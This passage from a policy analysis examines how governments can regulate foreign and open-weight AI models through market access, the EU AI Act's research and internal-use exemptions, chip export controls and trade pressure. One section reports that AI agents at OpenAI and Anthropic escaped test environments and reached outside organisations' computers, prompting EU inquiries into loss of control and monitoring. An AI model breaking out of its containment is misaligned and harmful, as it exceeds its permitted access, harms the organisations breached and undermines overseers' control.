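Chinese models have also spread outside the United States. Singapore, for example, based its national model on Qwen. Chinese companies give the weights away, sell services around them, and keep the customers who come to depend on both. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares this strategy to the way Huawei spread its telecom equipment.

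### The dispute over the committees' conclusions

The committees have taken a side in this debate. Both chairmen are Republicans who want Washington to support American open-weight models, and they chose three well-known companies as examples, not as a representative sample. Their report covers risks in much more detail than the downsides of restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny, which read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, the committees do not allege in those pages that any of the three companies broke a law.

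Their main comparison is with Huawei. Small American phone companies bought its equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made a similar point in Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, arguing that companies will always choose a lower price over security.

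DoorDash's evidence does not fit the comparison well. The company said it could move most of its uses to another model almost immediately, and the six-month estimate was for one model inside a larger system. Replacing a language model also doesn't require workers to climb masts. The difficulty the committees describe is real, but for a different reason, which is that a company may not know that a product it has bought contains a Chinese model. Labelling would remedy that and costs much less than $5 billion.

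*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, who sees the push for restrictions as an attempt by the leading closed laboratories to have the government "eliminate their open-source competition". It also reports that big AI companies or their allies have proposed limits on open models every few months. China's state-run Global Times, also an interested party, quoted experts who called the inquiry political and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). The warning about costs is still plausible, since low cost is one of the main reasons for choosing these models. An article in Just Security accepts that export controls still delay rivals in areas such as chip-making equipment, but argues that they can no longer decide who leads in AI when open weights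 and adapted models spread across every continent.

Critics of the committees have a weaker case on cyberattacks. Over several days in late September and early October 2026, intruders breached some of South Korea's largest banks. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea's privacy regulator had won changes from DeepSeek in 2025, but they applied to the company's service and could not restrict a criminal with a copy of the weights.

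### How far open weights are behind

The gap between open and closed models determines how much time a government gains by keeping a dangerous closed model off the market. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap looks larger in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

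The committees argue that nobody can safely assume a six-month lead any longer, especially in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's judgment in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model was comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's own developer had thought it too dangerous for general release. That implies a gap of about five months, close to Epoch AI's estimate. The disagreement is mostly about whether five months is long enough to prepare.

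If a government bars a closed model from sale until it passes a test, a downloadable model of similar ability may, on these figures, arrive within about three to six months. Software companies have that long to fix flaws in their products. The rule is more useful if the government treats it as a delay and plans how to use the time.

The best open-weight models are large. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, and its files take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory, so most people who want a model of that size will rent it from a host. Smaller versions run on a personal computer but are less capable. Size therefore leaves governments some control over the strongest models, though a criminal group can still rent or buy a server.

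### What Washington has considered

American officials have considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models but adopted few. No federal law prohibits private companies from using the models.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone supplying a listed company | Zhipu listed; DeepSeek approved for listing but held back |
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | The Defence Department and its contractors | Alibaba added in June |
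| Security advisory | Nobody, as it is advice | Issued in September, about copying |
| Liability for hosts | American companies that host the models | Proposed but not adopted |
| Supply chain rules | American companies using the models | Drafted but not adopted |
| Ban in federal work and critical infrastructure | Agencies, contractors, utilities | Recommended by the House committees |

The Commerce Department keeps a trade blacklist called the Entity List. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In November the department added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba over suspected smuggling of AI chips to China (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export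 Blacklist*, 2026), a reason unrelated to Alibaba's models.

The Entity List probably would not stop Americans from using Chinese AI models with published weights, although some reports describe it as a way to block American access to Chinese AI. The list requires a licence to supply American goods or technology to a listed company, and someone who downloads a public file supplies nothing to the company. Zhipu is already on the list, yet anyone can download its newest weights for free. A listing would still deter cautious businesses and complicate any contract for support or paid access. It might therefore reduce a Chinese developer's sales more than the use of its models.

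The Pentagon's list has a similar limit. The Pentagon added Alibaba in June (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*), but the list mainly restricts what the Defence Department may buy, so it did not stop Airbnb from using Qwen.

In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six developers, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The advisory gave American laboratories reason to watch for suspicious accounts, but it contained no instruction for DoorDash to change its software.

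A proposed executive order would have reached further, requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and pay if attackers compromised them. Commerce officials also circulated draft rules under their powers over supply chains. Both stalled after other officials objected to the effect on innovation, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and the administration was leaning towards procurement rules, the threat of listings and public warnings. One source described this approach as "slower and more durable" than a ban.

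The House committees made 12 recommendations, including keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for waivers. They also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers could trace where each one came from. The list would help where control is weakest, when a company gives a model a new name. With such a list, Anysphere's customers would have known from the start that its product used a Moonshot model.

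Requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under American law, and argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections in case they do. The question matters mainly for American developers, since a Chinese company publishing weights from China would not need an American licence.

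### Who can still be bound

Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models at the right chokepoints, where many users depend on a few suppliers. Looking for chokepoints is also useful for market access rules. A model developed in Hangzhou reaches Airbnb's help desk through several companies that a government can find, and the government can still enforce a rule on sales against those companies.

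Repositories are the easiest targets for regulators to identify. Hugging Face has staff in New York and Paris, and under the EU's Digital Services Act a regulator can send it the kind of notice that Berlin's regulator sent to Apple and Google about DeepSeek. A repository can remove a page within minutes. Removal slows the spread of a model that few people have downloaded, such as one altered to produce sexual images of children, but it does little once thousands of people have the model, because any of them can post it elsewhere.

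Cloud platforms matter more because they know their customers and are within reach of local courts. A government could require them to test any open-weight model before offering it, restore missing safeguards, and cut off customers who use it for attacks. Since the platform runs the model, it can add filters and do some of what the developer no longer can, but it cannot see the training data or undo a flaw built into the weights.

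Regulators can also reach banks, hospitals and power companies, which already answer to inspectors who can ask what software they run. A rule that a bank may use only models that have passed a certain test applies equally to a paid API and a free download, and it doesn't need the developer's cooperation. This is the strongest argument that market access rules still work despite open weights. Most economic use of AI happens in businesses that have something to lose, and they will obey a clear rule about which models they may use.

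Rules on the use of open-weight models apply to users rather than developers. If the EU required tests before any business could use a Chinese open-weight model, businesses or hosts would have to run the tests themselves. The Chinese developer Moonshot might cooperate to gain popularity, but it would lose little income in Europe by refusing if few Europeans pay it. Without the threat of losing paying customers, a developer has little financial reason to change its model, so regulators can only permit or forbid the models that already exist.

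Controls on sales cannot reach private use of open-weight models. A Chinese military project described by the House committees called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet. A criminal or a teenager can do the same at home with a smaller model, without any company's involvement after the download. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open weights. It could probably enforce one against companies, but enforcing it against individuals would require searching private computers, which democracies do only for the worst material and with a court's permission.

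Governments worry most about people who want to misuse a model, and those people are the least likely to use a licensed host or declare the model to an inspector. Controls on hosts and business users can therefore work well for problems of bias, privacy or reliability, but they are much weaker against cyberattacks or biological weapons, where one determined user with a private copy may be enough to cause the harm. The last useful time to address those dangers is before the weights go online, when only the developer and its own government can act.

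### Paid licences and limits from Beijing

Recent changes could give other governments more influence over Chinese developers. The House committees note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. For Kimi K2, Moonshot asked its biggest commercial users only to display the model's name. Meta and Tencent have long made the very largest companies apply for a licence.

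Charging a licence fee for an open-weight model gives governments a sale to block, which free release does not. Suppose European cloud platforms together pay a Chinese developer 8 million euros a year, and complying with EU rules costs the developer 6 million. If a government ordered the platforms to stop offering the model, the developer might lose 90 percent of that income, or 7.2 million. It would then do better to comply, even if nobody could ever collect a fine from it. Without licence income, it would have lost nothing by ignoring the rules.

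Charging also changes the developer's legal position. A model with such terms probably no longer counts as open source under the Commission's guidelines, so its developer would owe regulators and downstream companies the full set of documents and would need a representative in the EU. The developer could exclude Europe, as Tencent did, but it would lose the fees. Companies that give away weights to sell other services, a strategy Sharma describes, also have customers to lose because they sell cloud contracts and support.

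The Chinese government may also limit overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Its commerce ministry led meetings on the idea in June and early July 2026 with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters report based on three people familiar with the talks. The talks covered closed models as well as more open ones. The limits might apply only to future models, and officials had not decided whether or when to introduce them. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced ones would face a security review, and developers could not publish the most sensitive models or would have to keep them inside China.

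China could enforce such limits directly, since the developers are in its territory. If Beijing allowed paid access through an API but stopped the publication of weights, Chinese developers would again need to keep foreign customers, and conditions on sale would apply to them much as they do to OpenAI. If it barred foreign access to its best models altogether, foreign regulators would have no sales of those models to set conditions on, and businesses such as Airbnb would have to look elsewhere for their next model. The copies they already hold would keep working in either case.

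## Whether sales rules reach training, testing and internal use

A model can do harm before anyone buys it. A thief can steal its weights. An agent, which is a model that acts on its own through software tools, can get into somebody else's computers during a test. A company can also use the model to help design its successor with too little supervision. Companies often keep new models in-house for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and METR, an American group that tests AI models, estimated in 2026 that developers' internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones on average, as Pistillo notes.

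A developer that sells nothing in a territory has no market access there to lose. A laboratory in Hangzhou that serves only Chinese customers can therefore ignore the EU's rules unless the EU can collect a fine.

If an American company sells one model in the EU and keeps a stronger one for its own engineers, the EU has leverage over the company, but whether that leverage extends to the stronger model depends on how courts read several provisions of the AI Act that are hard to reconcile.

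### The exemptions for research and testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the AI Act until the developer places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A hospital trying a diagnostic tool on its patients is one example. But an agent that leaves a test environment without anyone intending it to does not fit this definition well.

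Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, even after they are in use. Pistillo thinks this exemption is much too narrow to cover a developer's whole laboratory, because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research, and only the scientific kind remains exempt from the Act once the system is in service.

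The AI Act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, to study the misbehaviour, would count as scientific research, but a model that a company uses to speed up the training of its next commercial product would not.

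The analogy helps with the question of purpose but less with scale, because nobody has decided how much computing corresponds to a tonne. A developer could also point to the GDPR, under whose recitals scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include applied and privately funded work. A court that preferred this comparison would exempt much more of the activity in a commercial laboratory.

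Article 3(63) also excludes from the definition of general-purpose models those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The EU AI Office's 2025 working paper *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* cites this alongside Recital 97, which limits the exclusion to models used solely for those purposes. The duties still apply if the developer later sells the model.

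### Models that never leave the company

Recital 97 also exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for third parties or affect people's rights. Under this test, a model that summarises minutes of staff meetings is outside the Act. A model that screens requests before they reach the company's public chatbot is probably covered, because the chatbot depends on the screening.

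Sales rules apply less clearly to the internal use that most worries safety researchers, in which an unreleased model writes code and runs experiments for the next model the company will sell. The developer can argue that the model is not essential to this work, because engineers could do it themselves more slowly. That argument gets weaker as the model takes over more of the work.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) concludes that the Act could cover an AI system that creates value for a company by helping to develop its successors. The paper reads Article 2(8) as exempting only the research that comes before the company starts using the system internally.

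Pistillo then uses Recital 97 to cover the model inside such a system. Under that recital, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Nearly every important internal model would qualify, because a model needs access to code, tools and computing to be useful, and adding those makes it part of a system.

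A company in San Francisco might give an unreleased coding agent to 50 engineers in its Dublin office. The agent is an AI system, and supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU counts as putting it into service. Under Recital 97, the model inside the agent is then on the market, so the company must meet the duties for general-purpose models. A court might reject this last step, because Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service only for systems, and a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

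The company could also easily keep the argument from applying by withholding the agent from the Dublin office. If only staff in San Francisco use it, it is not being used in the EU. The output trigger could still apply if they sent the agent's results to Dublin, but that trigger covers systems, not general-purpose models. A strict reading of the Act might therefore deprive European engineers of their best tools without making the agent any safer.

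California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The legislature did not have to rely on sales rules to reach internal use, because many of these companies have their headquarters and most of their researchers in the state.

### Duties that look back from a sale

The EU has a firmer claim to regulate the development of a model that the developer does sell there. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may come from its development as well as its sale and use. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Developers reserve computing power long in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The Commission says advanced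 models must undergo evaluation and a careful assessment of safeguards before they enter the EU market.

Signatories of the code of practice promise to manage a model's systemic risks throughout its life, and to continue developing it only if they judge those risks acceptable. Their reports to the AI Office must also describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

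These duties seem to conflict with the exemption for testing. One way to reconcile them is to treat the sale as the moment when earlier neglect becomes a breach. On this reading, a developer that skips its risk assessment in March and sells the model in Europe in June breaks the law in June. If it drops the model in May, it has not broken the law, whatever happened during the tests. A developer that expects to sell therefore has a reason to do the assessment in March.

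The outcome then depends on what counts as a single model. In the 2025 consultation, the AI Office proposed that a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives it its general abilities. Versions that the same company develops from that run normally count as the same model, while a new large run produces a new one. The Commission's final guidelines kept the same starting point. So a developer that sells one version in the EU must also consider the experimental versions built on the same run. The developer has no obligations for a stronger model from a later run until it places that model on the market.

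Some supporters of a broad reading would say that this separation hardly matters, because selling any advanced model opens the company's practices to review. Security is the best example. If the AI Office asks how a developer protects the model on sale from theft, a truthful answer describes the data centres, staff access and test environments that its unreleased models share. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent its first requests in August 2026 to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the requests covered protection against theft by people or by other AI systems, and the access companies give outside evaluators.

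However, the Act attaches its duties to models. It gives the Commission a right to information needed to judge compliance, and a developer can reply that compliance is not at issue for a model it has not sold. The consultation paper requires a separate risk assessment for each distinct model. A company that found the questions intrusive could also sell only its older models in Europe, which would narrow any review.

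The broad argument seems right about shared practices such as security, where a weakness that exposes the unreleased model usually exposes the marketed one too. It is much less convincing about how a company uses an unreleased model, because selling a chatbot in Paris does not oblige the developer to explain how many unreleased agents are running experiments in California or who is monitoring them.

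### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the computer systems of outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced on 14 October that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how companies use their models.

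Five days earlier, the Commission had called a special meeting of its scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission listed the subjects as loss of control over models, the ability to monitor them, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Members warned that leading laboratories were investing in more powerful models without adequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

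Lawyers immediately disputed the Commission's authority. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought the Act's drafters had never imagined agents escaping during tests, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this, telling Euronews that the Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, a model repository that operates worldwide. The OpenAI incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

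The comparison with escaped viruses explains why a government would want to act, but it does not supply a trigger for applying the EU's AI Act. Governments deal with such escapes through laws on laboratories, whereas the Act mostly regulates products. An effect on the market is enough to trigger South Korea's AI law, but Article 2(1) of the EU's Act includes no such trigger. A court might accept that stolen or damaged data in Europe is output "used in the Union", although nobody chose to use it there. Even then, the output trigger does not cover general-purpose models.

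*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a second theory, which Bloomberg reported on 4 December. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is better because it does not require treating an escape as a sale. It relies on Article 55, which already applies to both companies because they sell advanced models in the EU. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* points out that both companies also signed the code of practice, promising to reduce risks, report incidents and correct failures.

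The Commission would still have to connect the failure to a model on the market. That is straightforward if the agent ran on a version of a model already on sale in Europe, or on one the company later released there. If the agent ran on a model that was never released, the Commission would have to show that the same poor containment also endangered a marketed model.

Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings as early as December 2026, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission had also asked whether the incidents affected organisations based in the EU, which would matter most for the official's theory. No formal case had opened by 6 December. The Commission's rules on opening cases, hearing companies and imposing fines came into force on 10 August 2026, according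 to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Authorities in the companies' home country have had less trouble finding a legal basis. In October the FTC used its general consumer protection powers to demand documents on safety incidents from both companies. California has sued OpenAI over the incidents, and a legal nonprofit has sued it in San Francisco under the state's computer crime law. None of these actions depends on whether the model was on sale. European countries also have laws against computer intrusion, which protect a server in Paris wherever the intruder is. But those offences usually require intent, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at the companies intended a break-in.

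### How American drug law reaches foreign factories

Market access rules can reach deep into foreign production if lawmakers design them to. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the factories in India, China and Europe that make much of the medicine Americans take, even though it has no police powers there.

A foreign factory that makes drugs for the American market must register with the FDA, whose inspectors visit to check its equipment, records and laboratory tests against American manufacturing standards. The company may refuse to let them in, and the FDA has no right to force entry. But since 2012, American law has treated a drug as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, and nobody may sell an adulterated drug in the United States. The FDA puts the factory on an import alert, and border officials can then hold its shipments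 without testing them.

In September 2008 the FDA barred more than 30 drugs made by the generic drug maker Ranbaxy because of manufacturing failures at the two Indian factories that produced them. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to federal charges in 2013, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million. By January 2014 the FDA had barred products from four of Ranbaxy's Indian plants. The United States takes about a third of India's drug exports, so an Indian manufacturer's loss from being shut out of that market (q in the earlier formula) is very large.

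The FDA has often given foreign factories weeks of notice before inspections, which is enough time to clean up their records, and its inspectors need visas from the host government. It has also exempted some drugs from import bans when it feared a shortage. Yet for decades it has imposed American standards on production lines in other countries, which is more than any AI regulator has done.

| What makes it work for drugs | What exists for AI |
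|---|---|
| The product is a physical good | A model stays on a server or crosses the border as a file |
| Shipments pass through customs | No customs check; app stores, cloud hosts and internet providers are partial substitutes |
| Inspectors visit the place of production | The AI Office can demand documents and test a model remotely, but has no routine inspections of laboratories abroad |
| Buyers need an approved product | Most buyers may use any model; regulated businesses such as banks could face such a rule |

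AI models don't pass through customs, but when a company sells its model through a large cloud platform, the platform can block it almost as effectively as customs can stop a shipment. A government could also make laboratory inspections a condition of selling an advanced model, and treat a refusal as grounds for removing the model from the market without having to prove that it is dangerous. Developers that earn a lot in Europe would have to weigh the inspection against the loss of those sales, as Indian drug makers do with foreign inspections.

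The FDA inspects foreign factories because they send drugs to America, and it has no interest in a plant in Hyderabad that supplies only Indian patients. But an AI inspector would be most interested in the model that nobody outside the company can buy. The developer could reasonably ask why selling a product in Europe should depend on opening up unrelated work.

The other difference is what happens when a company refuses inspection. If a drug factory turns inspectors away, the FDA keeps its tablets out of the United States, which protects American patients even if the factory never changes. If an AI developer turns inspectors away and leaves the European market, its agents can still escape from a badly built test environment and break into computers in Europe. A ban on selling its models therefore protects Europeans from a dangerous laboratory only if it persuades the laboratory to change.

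### Control of chips and rented computing

Training and internal use both need large numbers of advanced chips, so a government that controls the chips can affect a laboratory that sells nothing in that government's market. The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China for several years. Chinese developers got round the restrictions by renting time on such chips in data centres outside China.

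On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule's core as a licence requirement for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Overseas data centres must identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

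CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that chips sold there will be diverted to other countries. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence.

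The department said openly that it wanted to make it harder for companies from the listed countries to train advanced models. No market access rule has that aim or could achieve it. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. This is a worst-case forecast, and a company that opposes the rule has some reason to overstate the damage. But no European fine or app store removal has threatened to slow a developer's research.

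A rough calculation shows why a complete cut-off would be difficult. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40 percent of that in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The training then takes

3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds,

which is about 1,450 chips running for two months. A determined company could hide that many chips among several data centres or buy them through intermediaries. The experiments before a training run, and the work of serving customers afterwards, usually need far more computing. Newer models also need more for the training itself. The controls are therefore likely to slow a developer's whole programme, while any single model of Kimi K2's size could still get through.

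Chip controls also affect how much work a laboratory can do but do not regulate how carefully it works. If Moonshot trains one model a year instead of two, it may test that model no better, and it has more reason to skip tests to save computing power. A licence could in principle require, for example, a secure test environment or a safety evaluation before a large training run. But the November rule depends on who the customer is, so a Chinese developer cannot gain access to the chips by adopting safer practices.

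Very few governments can use chips in this way. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of them. The US also claims authority under its export law over chips made abroad with American technology. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, while Japan supplies other essential equipment and South Korea much of the specialised memory. ABC News reports that some American senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on exports of chip-making equipment to China, which suggests that even the US depends heavily on other suppliers.

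The EU's share of this power, through ASML, is of little use against an American developer. The Dutch government could stop ASML from shipping machines to the factories that make everyone's chips, including Europe's, but it could not deny chips to OpenAI alone, and no dispute over laboratory testing would justify stopping the shipments. The governments of Kenya and Brazil have nothing to withhold, and Brazil is subject to the American licence requirement without having any say in it.

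Countries that host data centres have a different kind of leverage over foreign AI developers. If a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, the training happens on Malaysian territory, and Malaysian inspectors can enter the building. Malaysia could require the data centre to report large training runs or refuse customers that won't describe their safety tests. It would then be regulating development itself, although it builds none of the leading models. But customers could rent from a neighbouring country instead, and data centre operators have invested heavily in Malaysia partly because it welcomed them. Such a rule would also have little effect on American developers, which do much of their training at home.

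## Trade retaliation, trade law and joint rules among states

When a regulator fines a foreign AI company or bars it from selling, the company's government may retaliate, for example with tariffs on cars or steel. This makes enforcement expensive for the country that wrote the rule, even if the company would have complied. The United States and China, home to nearly all the leading developers, are also among the countries best able to retaliate.

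### American pressure on EU digital rules

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Ten days later President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on governments whose digital taxes, fines or rules he considered unfair to American companies. In a joint statement with the United States in August, the EU accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports. The two sides also promised action on "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the Commission maintained that it had not agreed to change any law. Within a week Trump threatened further tariffs, and limits on chip exports, against countries whose digital rules he disliked.

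The dispute intensified in December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act over misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. On 16 December the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) wrote that if the EU kept restricting American service providers by "discriminatory means", the United States would use "every tool at its disposal". According to The Jakarta Post's *US threatens countermeasures on European service providers after EU fines* (2025), Washington had also linked cuts in its steel tariffs to weaker EU digital rules.

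USTR named European companies that sell services in the United States and could face fees or restrictions, including DHL, SAP, Siemens, Spotify and, as Fortune (2025) noted, Mistral AI. Mistral is the EU's best-known developer of large models, so Washington was threatening to use access to the US market against a foreign AI company. The Commission replied that its rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers after EU fines*.

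The most likely legal tool was Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government investigate a foreign practice it considers unfair and then impose tariffs or other penalties. Transport Topics, citing an unnamed source, reported that officials were preparing a Section 301 investigation. Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) quoted a warning from the Office of the US Trade Representative that it would take a similar approach to countries outside Europe with "an EU-style strategy".

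A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and the other four led groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. European officials who bring cases against American companies now have a personal reason for caution, much as Clearview's managers do about travelling to Vienna.

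The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so one extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would cost roughly €5 billion a year, more than 40 times the fine on X. American buyers would pay part of that, but European exporters would lose sales.

### Whether the EU enforced its rules less

After USTR's threat, the Commission continued to act against AI companies. It opened its case on Grok six weeks later, began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026, and by December was considering formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. US pressure could still have affected the timing and size of penalties. The press reported that the EU's trade commissioner delayed the Google fine for several days in September 2025 while the EU waited for the United States to lower its tariffs on cars. The fine on X was also far below the legal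 maximum of 6 percent of worldwide turnover, though a first offence of this kind might have drawn a modest fine anyway. Outsiders cannot tell whether pressure also kept the Commission from opening other cases.

The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, is harder to interpret. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, in the middle of the American campaign, and some critics saw it as a concession. There are also good explanations from within Europe. Standards bodies were late with the technical standards companies needed to comply, and many member states had missed the deadline for naming their enforcement authorities. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on Europe's economy had become a guide for the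 Commission, asked for a pause in the high-risk rules.

The choice of duties to postpone also suggests that pressure from within Europe drove the delay. High-risk rules affect banks, employers and makers of medical devices and machinery, many of them European. The rules on general-purpose models affect American developers most, and lawmakers did not change their starting date. The Omnibus even added a ban on undressing apps, soon after the scandal over an American chatbot. The delay helped some American companies, since they also sell recruitment and credit software. Washington's complaints may have made it easier for the Commission to change course, but the delay would probably have happened without those complaints.

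American pressure has worked better on taxes, and on countries that depend more on exports to the United States. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, compared with about a fifth of the EU's. A country in Canada's position that wanted to order app stores to remove an American chatbot would have to expect the same pressure.

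### China's response

In October 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and said it stretched national security too far, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It urged Washington to revoke the order and use the two countries' new dialogue on AI, and it promised "all necessary measures" without naming any. Federal agencies were never important customers of Chinese developers, so Beijing had little reason to do much to defend those sales. China also keeps American chatbots out of its own market, which makes its complaint about unfair competition awkward.

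China has shown that it can retaliate by restricting exports that other countries need. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China then announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, the metals in magnets for cars, missiles and wind turbines. By November both governments had suspended their measures for a year. That autumn the Dutch government also took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order within weeks.

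Neither dispute was about selling AI models, but a European government that wanted to ban a Chinese model would have both in mind.

### What trade law allows

The World Trade Organization (WTO) exists partly to settle trade disputes by rules. An AI service sold online from abroad fits most naturally under the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which requires each member to treat services from all other members alike. A member must also keep its market open, and treat foreign services no worse than its own, in sectors where it has promised to do so.

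Governments wrote most of those promises in the 1990s, in categories such as "computer and related services", and could not have had chatbots in mind, but the promises may still cover them. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body, its court of appeal, held that a Chinese promise about distributing sound recordings covered music sold online. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that whether trade law applies to AI is debatable, but assume from this and other cases that it does.

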